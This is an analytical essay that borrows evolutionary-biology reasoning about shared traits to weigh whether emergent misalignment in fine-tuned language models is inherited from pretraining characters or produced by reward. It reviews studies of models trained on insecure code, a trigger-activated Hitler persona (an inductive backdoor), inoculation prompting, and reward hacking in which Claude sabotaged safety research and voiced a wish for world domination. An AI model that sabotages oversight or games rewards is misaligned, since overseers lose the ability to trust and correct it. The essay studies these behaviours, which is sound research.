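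Suppose two species share a trait, and p is the probability that any one species has it. If they have separate ancestors, the probability that both have the trait is p × p. If they have a very recent common ancestor, they almost always match, so the probability is about p. Both species are thus about 1/p times as likely to have the trait if they share a recent ancestor, which is 100 times for a trait found in one species in a hundred and 2 times for a trait found in half of them. Selection for a trait makes it common even in unrelated species, which raises p and weakens the evidence.

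If the common ancestor lived longer ago, the ratio in Sober and Steel's simplest model is

1 + ((1 − p)/p) · e^(−2rt)

where t is the time since that ancestor and r is the rate at which the trait changes. The last factor falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes. When it reaches one half, the ratio is 50.5 for the rare trait and 1.5 for the common one.

Sober and Steel prove that a shared trait favours common ancestry, whether selection or chance produced it, if five conditions hold:

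1. The probability that a species has the trait is the same under both hypotheses.
2. Given the state of the ancestors, each species has the trait independently of the other.
3. None of the probabilities is exactly 0 or 1.
4. Separate ancestors have the trait independently of each other.
5. Having an ancestor with the trait changes the probability of the trait in the same direction for both species.

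They give an example in which the fifth condition fails. A feature can take three forms, and an ancestor has the first, second or third with probability 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. One line of descent turns the first form into the second and leaves the third alone, while the other turns the third into the second and leaves the first alone. If the two species share an ancestor, both end up with the second form only if that ancestor had it, which has a probability of about 0.02. If they have separate ancestors, the probability that both end up with the second form is about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26, so the similarity favours separate ancestry.

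A trait's usefulness does not always weaken it as evidence of a common source. Sober and Steel find that Darwin's rule holds under directional selection, which pushes species towards a trait or away from it. In that case, shared harmful traits are the strongest evidence, followed by neutral traits and then useful ones. If the same holds for language models, the panic that accompanied Gemini's worse decisions in Pokémon is better evidence of inheritance than a habit that makes no difference to the game.

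Stabilising selection, which preserves a trait that a species already has, can make useful traits better evidence than neutral ones. Almost all living things use the same genetic code for the same purpose, and biologists regard this as strong evidence of common ancestry. The advantage grows with the number of possible alternatives. If all the alternatives are equally likely and neutral traits change twice as fast, stabilising selection can make the ratio about 2 times as large with ten alternatives and 16 times as large with a thousand.

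### The ratio for a pair of traits

In language models, both traits of a pair appear after narrow fine-tuning. Suppose harmful advice and praise of dictators would appear together with probability 0.3 if the model inherited the cluster, and 0.02 if training selected traits for usefulness. Observing both would then favour inheritance by a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.02 = 15. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the probabilities.

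Flattery and a confident tone are both useful traits, so finding them together is weaker evidence of inheritance. The probability of the pair is again 0.3 under inheritance, but it is 0.25 under selection, because raters may reward both traits. The ratio is 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, compared with 15 for the useless pair. Both pairs are equally likely under inheritance, so the ratios differ only because the useless pair is much less likely under selection.

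If inheritance and selection were equally probable beforehand, the useless pair would raise the probability of inheritance to 94%, while the useful pair would raise it to only 55%. Someone who initially thought selection was 15 times as probable as inheritance would consider them about equally probable after seeing the useless pair.

A third hypothesis may predict the useless pair as well as inheritance does. For example, the network might store the two ideas close together for reasons unrelated to characters. If this hypothesis also gives the pair a probability of 0.3, the ratio between it and inheritance is 1. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, inheritance and the third hypothesis would each end at 48% and selection at 3%. The pair would be strong evidence against selection but wouldn't help researchers choose between the other two. For that, they need an observation that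 the two hypotheses predict differently, such as what happens to the cluster when the characters in the text change.

Suppose harmful advice appears half the time under either explanation, because models learn it from the fine-tuning examples. Then the praise must appear in 60% of harmful models under inheritance (0.3 = 0.5 × 0.6) and 4% under selection (0.02 = 0.5 × 0.04). The harmful advice is equally likely under both explanations, so the ratio of 15 comes from the praise.

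A model that gives harmful advice without praising dictators is evidence for selection over inheritance. Helgeson (2016) explains in *Modus Darwin Reconsidered* that, in Sober's framework, a two-state trait that only one of the species has favours separate ancestry. The probability that a model gives harmful advice without the praise is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 under inheritance and 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48 under selection, a ratio of 2.4 in favour of selection. Three such models, if they were independent, would favour selection by a ratio of about 14 (2.4³), nearly cancelling the evidence from one model with both traits. Reporting only the models with strange companion traits therefore overstates the case for inheritance.

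Helgeson mainly objects that the ratio can depend on arbitrary choices. He imagines a bone that measures 1 cm in one species and 4 cm in another. If the possible lengths range from 1 to 10 cm, the ratio favours neither common nor separate ancestry. A range of 1 to 5 cm makes it favour separate ancestry, and a range of 1 to 15 cm makes it favour common ancestry. He sees no principled way to choose the range.

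When two useless traits appear together in a language model, the pairing is weaker evidence of a common source if researchers chose the second trait after seeing the results. Suppose that any of 50 useless traits would have surprised them, and that each has a 2% chance of appearing by accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one appears is 64%, so researchers can't pick out the strangest trait afterward and treat it as a 2% coincidence. They should name the second trait before the experiment.

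### Forelimbs and personas

The human hand, the bat's wing and the porpoise's paddle contain the same bones in the same relative positions because evolution adapted a common ancestor's limb to different uses. Marks and colleagues compare that limb to a pretrained language model's ability to portray characters with goals. They think later training is more likely to adapt this ability than to build a separate goal-directed system from scratch.

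Marks and colleagues use the comparison to explain why a network would reuse personas, but not to infer that a useless companion trait came from the text. That inference is a reconstruction that combines their comparison with Darwin's rule. Using likelihood ratios for clusters of traits is also a reconstruction, and both steps need a separate defence.

Forelimbs are useful, so they don't fit Darwin's rule in its simplest form. But their usefulness doesn't explain why limbs with such different purposes have the same arrangement of bones. The equivalent in language models would be the same cluster of traits appearing after very different kinds of fine-tuning. The evidence for this is mixed. Fine-tuning on insecure code, bad advice and harmless cheating has in each case led to broad misbehaviour, but Wang and colleagues found that models trained on code and models trained on advice misbehaved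 in different proportions.

Biologists may not know whether two species have a common ancestor, whereas everyone agrees that a language model learned from its pretraining text. The question is whether this cluster of traits came from that text. When a model is fine-tuned on bad medical advice, those examples are the obvious source of the bad medical advice it gives, but they do not explain why it also praises dictators more often. The model may have inherited the connection between the two traits from the pretraining text, so the argument can still hold despite the problem of the manuscript with two sources.

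Sober and Steel's fourth condition is also doubtful for language models. Text and reward are not fully independent sources, because the people who score replies have much the same tastes as the people who write the text. If people enjoy flattery, novels will contain successful flatterers and raters will reward flattering replies. A model could then resemble the flatterers in novels without inheriting anything from them. This is less of a problem for praise of dictators, which few raters are likely to reward.

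### Useless traits tied to useful ones

Darwin recognised that selection for one feature can change others, through what he called "correlation of growth". One reason is that a single gene can have several effects. White cats with blue eyes are often deaf, for example, because a gene that whitens the coat can also damage hearing. A breeder who selects for white coats will therefore get more deaf cats without selecting for deafness.

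Training can also spread a useless trait if the network already ties it to a useful one. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the network ties harmful advice to praise of dictators for reasons unrelated to the text. Selection would produce both traits with probability 0.3 if the tie exists and 0.02 if it doesn't, which averages to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.076. If inheritance would produce both with probability 0.3, the ratio in its favour falls from 15 to about 4 once the possible tie is counted.

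If the tie itself came from people in the text, the model inherited the cluster even though reward made it more common.

### Uses that nobody has thought of

A trait may seem useless only because nobody has discovered its use. Even the human tailbone has a use, as an anchor for pelvic floor muscles. It is still good evidence of descent from animals with tails, because an anchor does not have to be made of small tail vertebrae. Similarly, raters might reward bold opinions, which would explain why a model is outspoken but not why it admires dictators.

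Suppose there is a 10% chance that some overlooked reward favours both traits, and that the pair would then have a probability of 0.25 under selection. The average probability under selection becomes 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.043, and the ratio falls to about 7. The possibility of an overlooked reward also limits how strong the evidence can be. Even if the pair were impossible without that reward, its probability under selection would still be 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the ratio could not exceed 12. Examining what the training rewarded could raise that limit, but finding a stranger companion trait would not.

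Finding a use for a trait would not prove that the trait was selected for that use. Young mammals have sutures, the joints between skull bones, which help the head pass through the birth canal. Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles have them too, although they only have to escape from a broken egg. As Sober reconstructs the argument, the common ancestor probably had sutures before live birth evolved, so they did not evolve to make birth easier. The same reasoning is behind looking for a connection between two traits in a pretrained network, before it is trained with any reward.

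### Several traits with one cause

A misaligned model may have more than one useless trait. Suppose it praises dictators, boasts that it will rule the world and sneers at the poor, and each trait has a ratio of 15. Multiplying the ratios would give 3,375. Sober also multiplies the ratios for separate traits, but Helgeson points out that this assumes the traits evolve independently. He calls the assumption "certainly not true", although it is a standard simplification in research on genetic data.

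This calculation requires the traits to be independent under the rival hypothesis. Suppose a model already gives harmful advice and praises dictators, and researchers then discover that it sneers at the poor. Under inheritance, the sneering might have a probability of 0.9, since the same sort of character would do it. If the sneering is a separate accident under selection, with a probability of 0.04, the discovery multiplies the ratio by 22.5. But if the accident that produced the praise would also produce the sneering, as a faulty grader that rewarded shocking statements would, the probability is 0.9 under both hypotheses and the discovery doesn't change the ratio.

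A companion trait is therefore stronger evidence of a common source if it has little to do with the other traits except that the same people have them. For example, the model that learned outdated bird names then said that the United States has 38 states, and it is hard to think of a reward or a similarity in meaning that would connect the two. Sneering at the poor is much closer in meaning to praising dictators, so finding those two together is weaker evidence.

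Results from repeated experiments can also share a cause. If ten manuscripts descend from one faulty copy, they all repeat its mistake, but an editor counts that mistake only once. Many of the models in this research were pretrained on similar web pages, and several were trained on the same insecure code. Finding the same cluster in ten of them is therefore weaker evidence than finding it in ten models with unrelated training.

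## Experiments that change what the training data imply about the character

The likelihood ratios for clusters of traits relied on invented probabilities. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by changing what the training examples suggest about the speaker's character. If models inherit traits from characters in text, such changes should alter the side effects of training, even when the examples are harmless. If training instead selects traits for their usefulness, the side effects should depend on what training favours, so changing the speaker's apparent character should make little difference as long as the scores or example replies stay the same.

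### Harmless facts about a harmful man

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment with outdated bird names. Training favoured only the old names, so selection does not predict the accompanying belief that the US has 38 states.

The same paper describes two cases in which the companion traits are harmful. Dubiński and colleagues, who reused the data from one of them, describe the setup. The data contain 90 questions with answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography. For example, when the user asks for a favourite composer, the Assistant names Wagner. Every question also includes an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. The other 3,000 examples are ordinary requests and school mathematics problems without this instruction, and the model wrote the replies to them itself.

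After this training, GPT-4.1 calls itself ChatGPT and behaves well in normal conversations. When a question includes the formatting instruction, the model tends to answer as Hitler and becomes broadly misaligned. In Dubiński and colleagues' runs, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard test questions were misaligned.

No single answer identifies Hitler, since many other people love Wagner, for example. But if each answer fit one person in ten and the answers were independent, nine of them together would fit only one person in a billion, and the training data contain 90. A network that treats the examples as evidence about the speaker could therefore identify the speaker as Hitler and adopt his other opinions too.

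A taste in music is the clearest example of a useless trait that accompanies another. Loving Wagner and being willing to give dangerous advice don't help with each other, and they have little in common in meaning. By contrast, insecure code and bad medical advice both harm the person who asked, so a model could learn a general habit of harming users from the code alone. The answer about Wagner contains no harm for the model to generalise, and its obvious connection to harmful views is a person who had both.

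Selection can explain part of this result. All 90 answers fit one character, so strengthening that character may be an easier way to match them than storing 90 separate facts. In that sense, playing Hitler is useful in training, but expressing his views on other subjects is not, because the harmless answers don't require it.

In the other case, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to respond like the good Terminator from *Terminator 2*, who protects people. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the murderous Terminator from that film. Training had favoured the opposite behaviour, so the model must have learned to connect the year with the killer from text about the films, rather than extending a trained habit too far.

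Both cases involve a famous individual, which limits what they show about the dictator-praising models. Once a network has identified Hitler, it only has to reproduce what text says about him. Insecure code doesn't identify anyone, so a model trained on it could only inherit admiration for tyrants from a type of person.

### Odd tastes that come with harmful answers

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar effect without a famous individual. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on conversations in which the Assistant states unpopular tastes in music, art, colours and architecture, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, which have nothing to do with taste, while models trained on popular tastes did not. The same pattern appeared more weakly in GPT-4.1-mini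 and Qwen 2.5 32B.

Selection predicts that these models will also have odd tastes in films or food, because such tastes resemble what the examples favour, but it doesn't predict harmful answers. Inheritance predicts harmful answers only if people in text who have such tastes are also more likely to be malicious, which is not obvious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless "perceives" malign intent in the examples. Their speaker might be a troll who gives absurd answers on purpose, which would fit the sarcasm features that Wang and colleagues found in misaligned models.

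Alternatively, any departure from the Assistant's usual answers might weaken the whole character, including its good behaviour. The control doesn't rule this out, because an ordinary assistant would probably express popular tastes anyway. A better control would use tastes that are just as rare but suggest a gentle person, such as a love of hand-knitted tea cosies. If those tastes also led to harmful answers, the departure from the usual Assistant would be the cause, rather than the sort of person the tastes imply.

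### The same code for a different reason

Researchers can also keep the replies the same and change the request. In the original study of insecure code, Betley, Tan and colleagues included a control with the same Assistant replies as the main experiment, but in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers explained that the request accounts for the code without any malice on the Assistant's part.

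This is what inheritance predicts, since a decent assistant would also write vulnerable code for a teacher. Selection in its simplest form predicts no difference, because the model has to match the same replies. A more careful version could allow for a difference, because the model now needs to learn only to follow an unusual instruction.

Inoculation prompting turns this control into a technique. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example as a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), then tested the models without it. Training with the prompt greatly reduced misalignment from examples of insecure code, harmless cheating and unpopular tastes.

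Without the added sentence, the models kept the narrow behaviour they had been trained on. They still wrote insecure code, and they still chose unpopular options, such as *Sharknado* over *The Godfather*, much more often than usual. But most of the harmful answers were gone, so the odd tastes alone do not produce the harm. It also depends on how the training presents the speaker.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the technique independently and tested it in four settings. They trained small models on code that passes only the visible test, flattering replies to mathematics questions, toxic replies to forum posts, and restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern. Reviews that mentioned ambience always had high ratings, and the others always had low ones. Training with the best instruction to rely on this pattern recovered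 most of the accuracy that the models otherwise lost when the pattern no longer held.

Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. Instructions that did so more strongly generally gave better protection afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the model had only been pretrained, and none of the instructions brought out the behaviour, so they could not be ranked this way.

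The restaurant result shows that inoculation can work when no character is involved, because overrating ambience does not make a model morally worse. Tan and colleagues found the same with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said the model always speaks Spanish, the model later answered in English, though often still in capitals.

They think the prompt works by making the replies less surprising. If the prompt raises the probability of a flawed reply from 0.01 to 0.5, the training penalty, −ln(p), falls from about 4.6 to 0.7, so training changes the model less. The success of inoculation is therefore not in itself evidence that models inherit traits from characters, though inheritance may explain why training without the prompt causes such broad harm.

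Characters play a clearer role in another of their experiments. They first trained a small Qwen model to answer in German when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. They then trained it on German replies. When this second stage used an ordinary prompt, the model began to speak German as Bob too, but when it used the prompt "You are Alice", the model kept speaking Spanish as Bob. If the researchers skipped the first stage, the Alice prompt did not keep the model from speaking German as Bob.

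So the model's earlier knowledge of which character spoke German controlled how far the effects of the later training spread. Speaking German is as useless to Alice as praising dictators is to a bad adviser. The effect was weaker when Alice's trait was writing in capitals, where her name worked less well as an inoculation than a direct statement of the trait did.

### Cheating that earns the same reward

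Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test than supervised fine-tuning because it has scores that researchers can hold constant. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, a study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in a training set-up like the one Anthropic uses for its products. Marks and colleagues report that the training also led Claude to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked for cheating during training, that desire disappeared. Dubiński and colleagues report that this technique, called inoculation, reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%.

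Training rewarded cheating whether or not the prompt asked for it. If the sabotage and the talk of domination had appeared because they helped the model cheat, they should have appeared in both cases. On the inheritance view, they depend on what the cheating implies about the character, and cheating on request implies little. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the request interrupts an association between cheating and misalignment that the model learned in pretraining.

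The behavioral selection model also predicts a fall, because a language model that follows instructions then earns the full reward, and training is less likely to strengthen a desire for reward at any cost. That desire could lead a language model to sabotage safety research that might expose its cheating. But it poorly explains why a language model would openly wish for world domination, which earns no reward.

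Training a model on requests to cheat for a malicious purpose would help to separate the two explanations. Suppose a user asks for code that passes the tests dishonestly so that he can defraud a hospital. A model that follows instructions would still earn the full reward, so selection predicts as little wider misalignment as it does when the request is innocent. Inheritance predicts more, because an assistant that willingly helps with the fraud is probably a bad character.

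### Whether the prompt only confines the behaviour

All these results might have a simpler explanation, which is that the added prompt just teaches the model to misbehave when it sees similar prompts. Researchers who test the model without the prompt would then find little misbehaviour, but they would learn nothing about the character the examples imply.

In Tan and colleagues' experiments with insecure code, a prompt stating that the model's code often contains a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment. A placebo with nearly the same wording, which said instead that users often ask for code, did not, and neither did a meaningless trigger phrase. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions, such as to answer in English, gave much less protection. These results are evidence against the idea that any unusual prompt can confine misbehaviour, since an irrelevant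 prompt should then work as well as a relevant one. The insecure code and odd tastes that remained without the prompt are also evidence against it, since confinement should have affected them too.

But part of the explanation is that the misalignment is confined to prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions to the models trained on insecure code written for teaching, inside prompts about preparing class materials. These prompts said the answer would not contain deliberate errors. GPT-4.1's misaligned answers rose from almost none to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3%.

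The teaching request evidently explained the code only in part, since a complete explanation should have left no bad character for a classroom prompt to bring out. Still, 7.1% is far below the 43.3% that GPT-4.1 reached under the Python-string prompt after training on mostly unrequested insecure code. This comparison is rough because the two prompts differ.

Dubiński and colleagues found a stronger effect when they inoculated models against the Hitler data by adding the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. This suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs, and they excluded the tenth. The table gives results for test questions that include the formatting instruction from the training data.

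| Training and test prompt | Gives its name as Hitler | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not inoculated, no system prompt in the test | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculated, no system prompt in the test | Almost never | 6% |
| Inoculated, training prompt restored in the test | Nearly 100% | 13% |

Restoring the inoculation prompt made the models call themselves Hitler far more often than models that had never been inoculated. A prompt telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also brought Hitler back at substantial rates. This is hard to describe as a reasonable inference about who is speaking, because the instruction rules out the character that appears. The words the two prompts share seem to matter more here than their meaning. Another inoculation prompt, mentioning a well-known person from the twentieth century, suppressed the name in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it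 back.

The table also gives some evidence on whether the traits belong to one character. The name is about three times as common in the inoculated models as in those without inoculation, but misaligned answers rise only from 11% to 13%. If the harmful views always came with the persona, misaligned answers should have risen more. However, the misalignment questions rarely require political opinions, and a model playing Hitler could give a harmless answer about how to make money.

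This type of confinement seems to depend on how surprising the training replies are. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the training prompt was present in the test, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the false answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, the model was learning replies that the prompt had already led it to give. Training on written reasoning as well as answers also lowered the rate, from 6.3% to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

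In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' models also reasoned before answering. Both conditions should weaken confinement. When the team instead rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and fine-tuned a model on those episodes, the wider misalignment remained, especially in tasks where the model used tools. But the team's main tests did not include the training prompt, so they cannot show how much misalignment that prompt would bring back. Dubiński and colleagues' prompts brought back misalignment as broad as ordinary emergent misalignment.

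### Replies written in character

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the character more obvious in the training data. They had a model answer users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character. They then fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on the replies. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the incorrect advice from Wang and colleagues, which was written without an assigned character.

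The models trained on evil replies became much more misaligned, while those trained on incorrect advice scored near zero on misalignment. Training on incorrect advice lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but training on evil replies hardly changed them, so a general loss of ability does not explain the misalignment.

Inheritance predicts this difference, because openly malicious replies are better evidence of a malicious character than mistakes are. But selection predicts it too, because training on the evil replies reinforces malice and not just error, and some of that malice could carry over to other subjects. The near-zero result for incorrect advice is also unusual, since Vetter and colleagues found substantial misalignment in similar open models after training on harmful advice. To favour inheritance more clearly, the comparison would need to measure a trait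 that belongs to the evil character but never appears in the training replies.

### Traits from people in stories

In the experiments so far, the Assistant itself gives the training replies. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether the Assistant also picks up traits from people it only writes about. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short synthetic stories in which one person asks another for advice. In each example, the user requests a story and the Assistant writes it. In some stories, the adviser is helpful until the other person insults him, then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. In the rest, everyone stays polite and the advice is good.

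The researchers then had another model hold ordinary conversations with the Assistant about subjects such as medicine, finance and home safety. In half of the conversations, the other model insulted the Assistant midway. For each model tested, a language model judged whether the Assistant gave harmful advice in 720 conversations with an insult and 720 without one.

| Stories in the training data | Harmful advice to polite users | Harmful advice to rude users |
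|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 benign stories | 0% | 0.9% |
| 5,900 benign and 100 sabotage stories | 0% | 16% |

The rate for rude users was even higher with 2,000 sabotage stories. In one example, the Assistant gave safe advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then helped a rude user bypass it.

A model can match the stories without sabotage in chats, so selection for matching does not directly predict the sabotage. Inheritance from characters does predict it, if the Assistant counts as another character of the same kind. The sabotage could still be a shallow verbal habit, but the insults and harmful advice took different forms in different stories, and the test conversations covered new situations.

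A second experiment makes a verbal habit a less likely explanation. The researchers wrote stories in which an adviser's posture and movements suggest that she dislikes spreadsheets, although she never says so and gives good advice about them. In other stories, they suggest that she enjoys spreadsheets. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, on one of these sets or on neutral stories, then asked the Assistant to choose between a spreadsheet task and one involving emotional support. It chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after the stories of enjoyment, 43% after the neutral stories and 16% after the stories of dislike.

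The preference also spread to tasks that the stories never mentioned. Models trained on the stories of enjoyment chose logic puzzles over requests for comforting films or books 61% of the time, compared with 36% after neutral stories. People who enjoy spreadsheets may well enjoy puzzles, so this looks like a small cluster of traits inherited from a type of person. It could also reflect a similarity between the tasks.

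### Bees, crows and universities

To find out which characters influence the Assistant, the researchers gave different types of characters different quirks. In one set of stories, a helpful adviser starts talking about bees whenever someone tells him not to do something. In another, a dismissive adviser responds to the same trigger by talking about crows. Each set contained 4,000 stories, and the trigger appeared in half of them. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on both sets together, then repeated the experiment with the bees and crows swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

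They chose nonsensical quirks so that, if the Assistant adopted one, it must have come from the stories and not from a side effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is unlikely to make a model talk about bees by accident, but it can evidently change ordinary preferences for reasons that have little to do with the intended lesson. In their experiment on moral opinions, GPT-4.1 originally chose a charity for future generations over one for people alive today 16.3% of the time. After training on stories that argued for both priorities, without favouring either, it did so 69.2% of the time.

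The Assistant adopted the helpful adviser's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. The researchers use the term "affinity effect" for the Assistant's tendency to take on traits more often from characters who resemble it. The difference was smaller when the other character was a polite person asking for help. The Assistant then adopted the adviser's quirk in about 30% of conversations and the other person's in about 20%.

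When a system prompt made the Assistant dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk became the more common one. The model had therefore learned both quirks, and which one appeared depended on the character it was writing as. This is close to the evidence needed for the argument from useless companions. Talking about crows does not help anyone be dismissive, and the system prompt didn't mention crows. The model produced the two traits together because they had occurred together in a type of person in the training text.

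Similar wording could explain some of this, since a polite story and a polite chat have much in common before the trigger appears. To control for this, researchers wrote stories about advisers who own university mugs or sweatshirts and filled in the university's name last, so that only the name distinguished the two types of character. One type had items from elite universities such as Yale, and the other from less prestigious ones. When someone was confused, one type made odd references to otters and the other to octopuses. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite characters' quirk 49.6% of the time and the other characters' quirk 21.7% of the time.

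The test conversations never said the Assistant had attended a university, so the difference can't come from a match between universities in the stories and the chat. The researchers infer that the network represents the Assistant as more like people from elite universities. This may be because the Assistant has expert knowledge of many subjects, or because representing it that way helped during later training. In the second case, usefulness would have helped determine which people the Assistant resembles, even if their quirks came from text.

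### A possible conflict with the persona selection model

*Story Imprinting* suggests that its results may conflict with the persona selection model. On that model, training examples are evidence about the Assistant, but a story about someone who talks about bees is not direct evidence about the assistant who wrote it. The quirks are also too arbitrary to belong to any coherent persona from pretraining. For example, the researchers invented a helpful adviser who discusses bees whenever someone forbids him to do something, and the pretraining text probably contained no such character.

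They propose that the network learns transitions between internal states. From stories, it learns to write about bees after the state that represents "a helpful person has just been told not to do something". A chat produces a similar state, so the network writes about bees there too. This account requires only that the states be similar enough, not that the network infer anything about who the Assistant is.

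A defender of the persona selection model could reply that the stories changed what the network predicts about helpful people, and that the Assistant is one of them. This modest extension weakens the idea that later training mainly selects among characters the network has already learned. It weakens the general claim of inheritance less, because the stories did contain people in whom the traits occur together.

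These results are also hard to reconcile with Vetter and colleagues' finding that human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment. Unlike those pages, the synthetic stories repeat the same combination of traits thousands of times, with a clear trigger. When the researchers trained a pretrained model on similar stories mixed with text more like a normal pretraining set, the difference between the rival characters' quirks became much smaller. Ordinary writing pairs admiration for tyrants with disregard for others less consistently than these stories paired dismissiveness with crows. The experiments therefore show that this kind of inheritance is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

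The same design could test the case of dictators more directly. Researchers could train a model on stories in which malicious advisers talk about crows and kind ones talk about bees, then fine-tune it on bad medical advice that mentions neither. If narrow fine-tuning moves the Assistant towards malicious characters, the model should talk more about crows and less about bees as its advice gets worse. Talking about crows would then be a useless trait that came from the stories, since nothing in the medical examples favoured it.

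## Useless traits that reward or shared representations can also produce

Even if a useless trait can pass from characters in stories to the Assistant, a particular model may have acquired it in another way. The fifth premise of the argument is that no other cause explains the combination of praise for dictators and harmful advice as well as inheritance from text does. At least four other causes are worth considering: an overlooked reward, a general notion of bad answers, hidden patterns in the training data, and damage to the network's ability to keep characters distinct.

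### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors over several generations of models, starting with GPT-5.1. The company first investigated in November 2025, after users complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few of the creatures asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

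The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most of the creature mentions came from one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The system prompt for this personality, called "Nerdy", asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

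OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare replies the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the data sets, it tended to give higher scores to the replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

This explained the goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt but not the ones elsewhere. The signal applied only when that prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it as with it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded replies mentioned creatures, and the model began to mention them more often. Developers then used the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. The fine-tuning data for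 GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids talking about creatures, including pigeons, unless they are unambiguously relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

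The argument requires a trait that is useless everywhere, but the goblins raised the reward under Nerdy. In an ordinary conversation about tax returns, they helped no user, served no goal of the model and had never earned a reward. Someone who studied only such conversations would have called the habit useless and looked for its source in fantasy novels. The case therefore mainly casts doubt on the second premise, that the companion trait is useless, since a trait can be useless where researchers find it and still be common because it was rewarded elsewhere.

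In the earlier example with likelihood ratios, a 10% chance of an overlooked reward reduced the ratio in favour of inheritance from 15 to about 7. For someone who raises that chance to 30% because of the goblins, the probability of the pair under selection becomes 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.089, and the ratio falls to about 3.4. A 30% chance seems fair for a commercial model with dozens of reward signals, but it is too high for a model that researchers fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Anyone can search those examples for dictators, and the original model, which had already been trained with all of the company's rewards, almost never praised them.

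### Nerds in the training text

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes, so something other than the reward must have produced the first goblins. The training text is an obvious candidate. People who write the way the Nerdy prompt describes often play fantasy games, and engineers have blamed gremlins for mechanical faults since the Second World War. A model prompted to write like them would probably mention these creatures more than usual even before any reward. If the reward came from another language model, that model may have learned the same association and scored replies that mention goblins as nerdier.

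OpenAI argues that if the goblins merely reflected a broad internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly. This is a good argument against that explanation, but it doesn't count against inheritance from nerdy characters, which would also make the creatures cluster under Nerdy.

The equal proportional increases are more informative. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If training adds a fixed amount b to the score for "goblin", it multiplies the odds of that word by e^b in every context. With b = 2.3, the odds rise tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100 under Nerdy and from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10,000 elsewhere. A general boost to creature words would therefore produce the pattern OpenAI saw. If the ordinary Assistant had become more of a nerd, mentions outside Nerdy would also have risen, but there would be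 no particular reason to expect the same proportional increase as under Nerdy.

To distinguish the two, OpenAI could look at nerdy traits that the reward ignored. Suppose the reward didn't score quoting science fiction or correcting people's terminology. If the ordinary Assistant did more of both as it mentioned goblins more often, a character had spread, but if only the mentions of creatures increased, the reward had spread a habit of vocabulary. Without that measurement, my guess at the simplest explanation is that text connected goblins with nerds and the reward made goblins common.

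### One general notion of a bad answer

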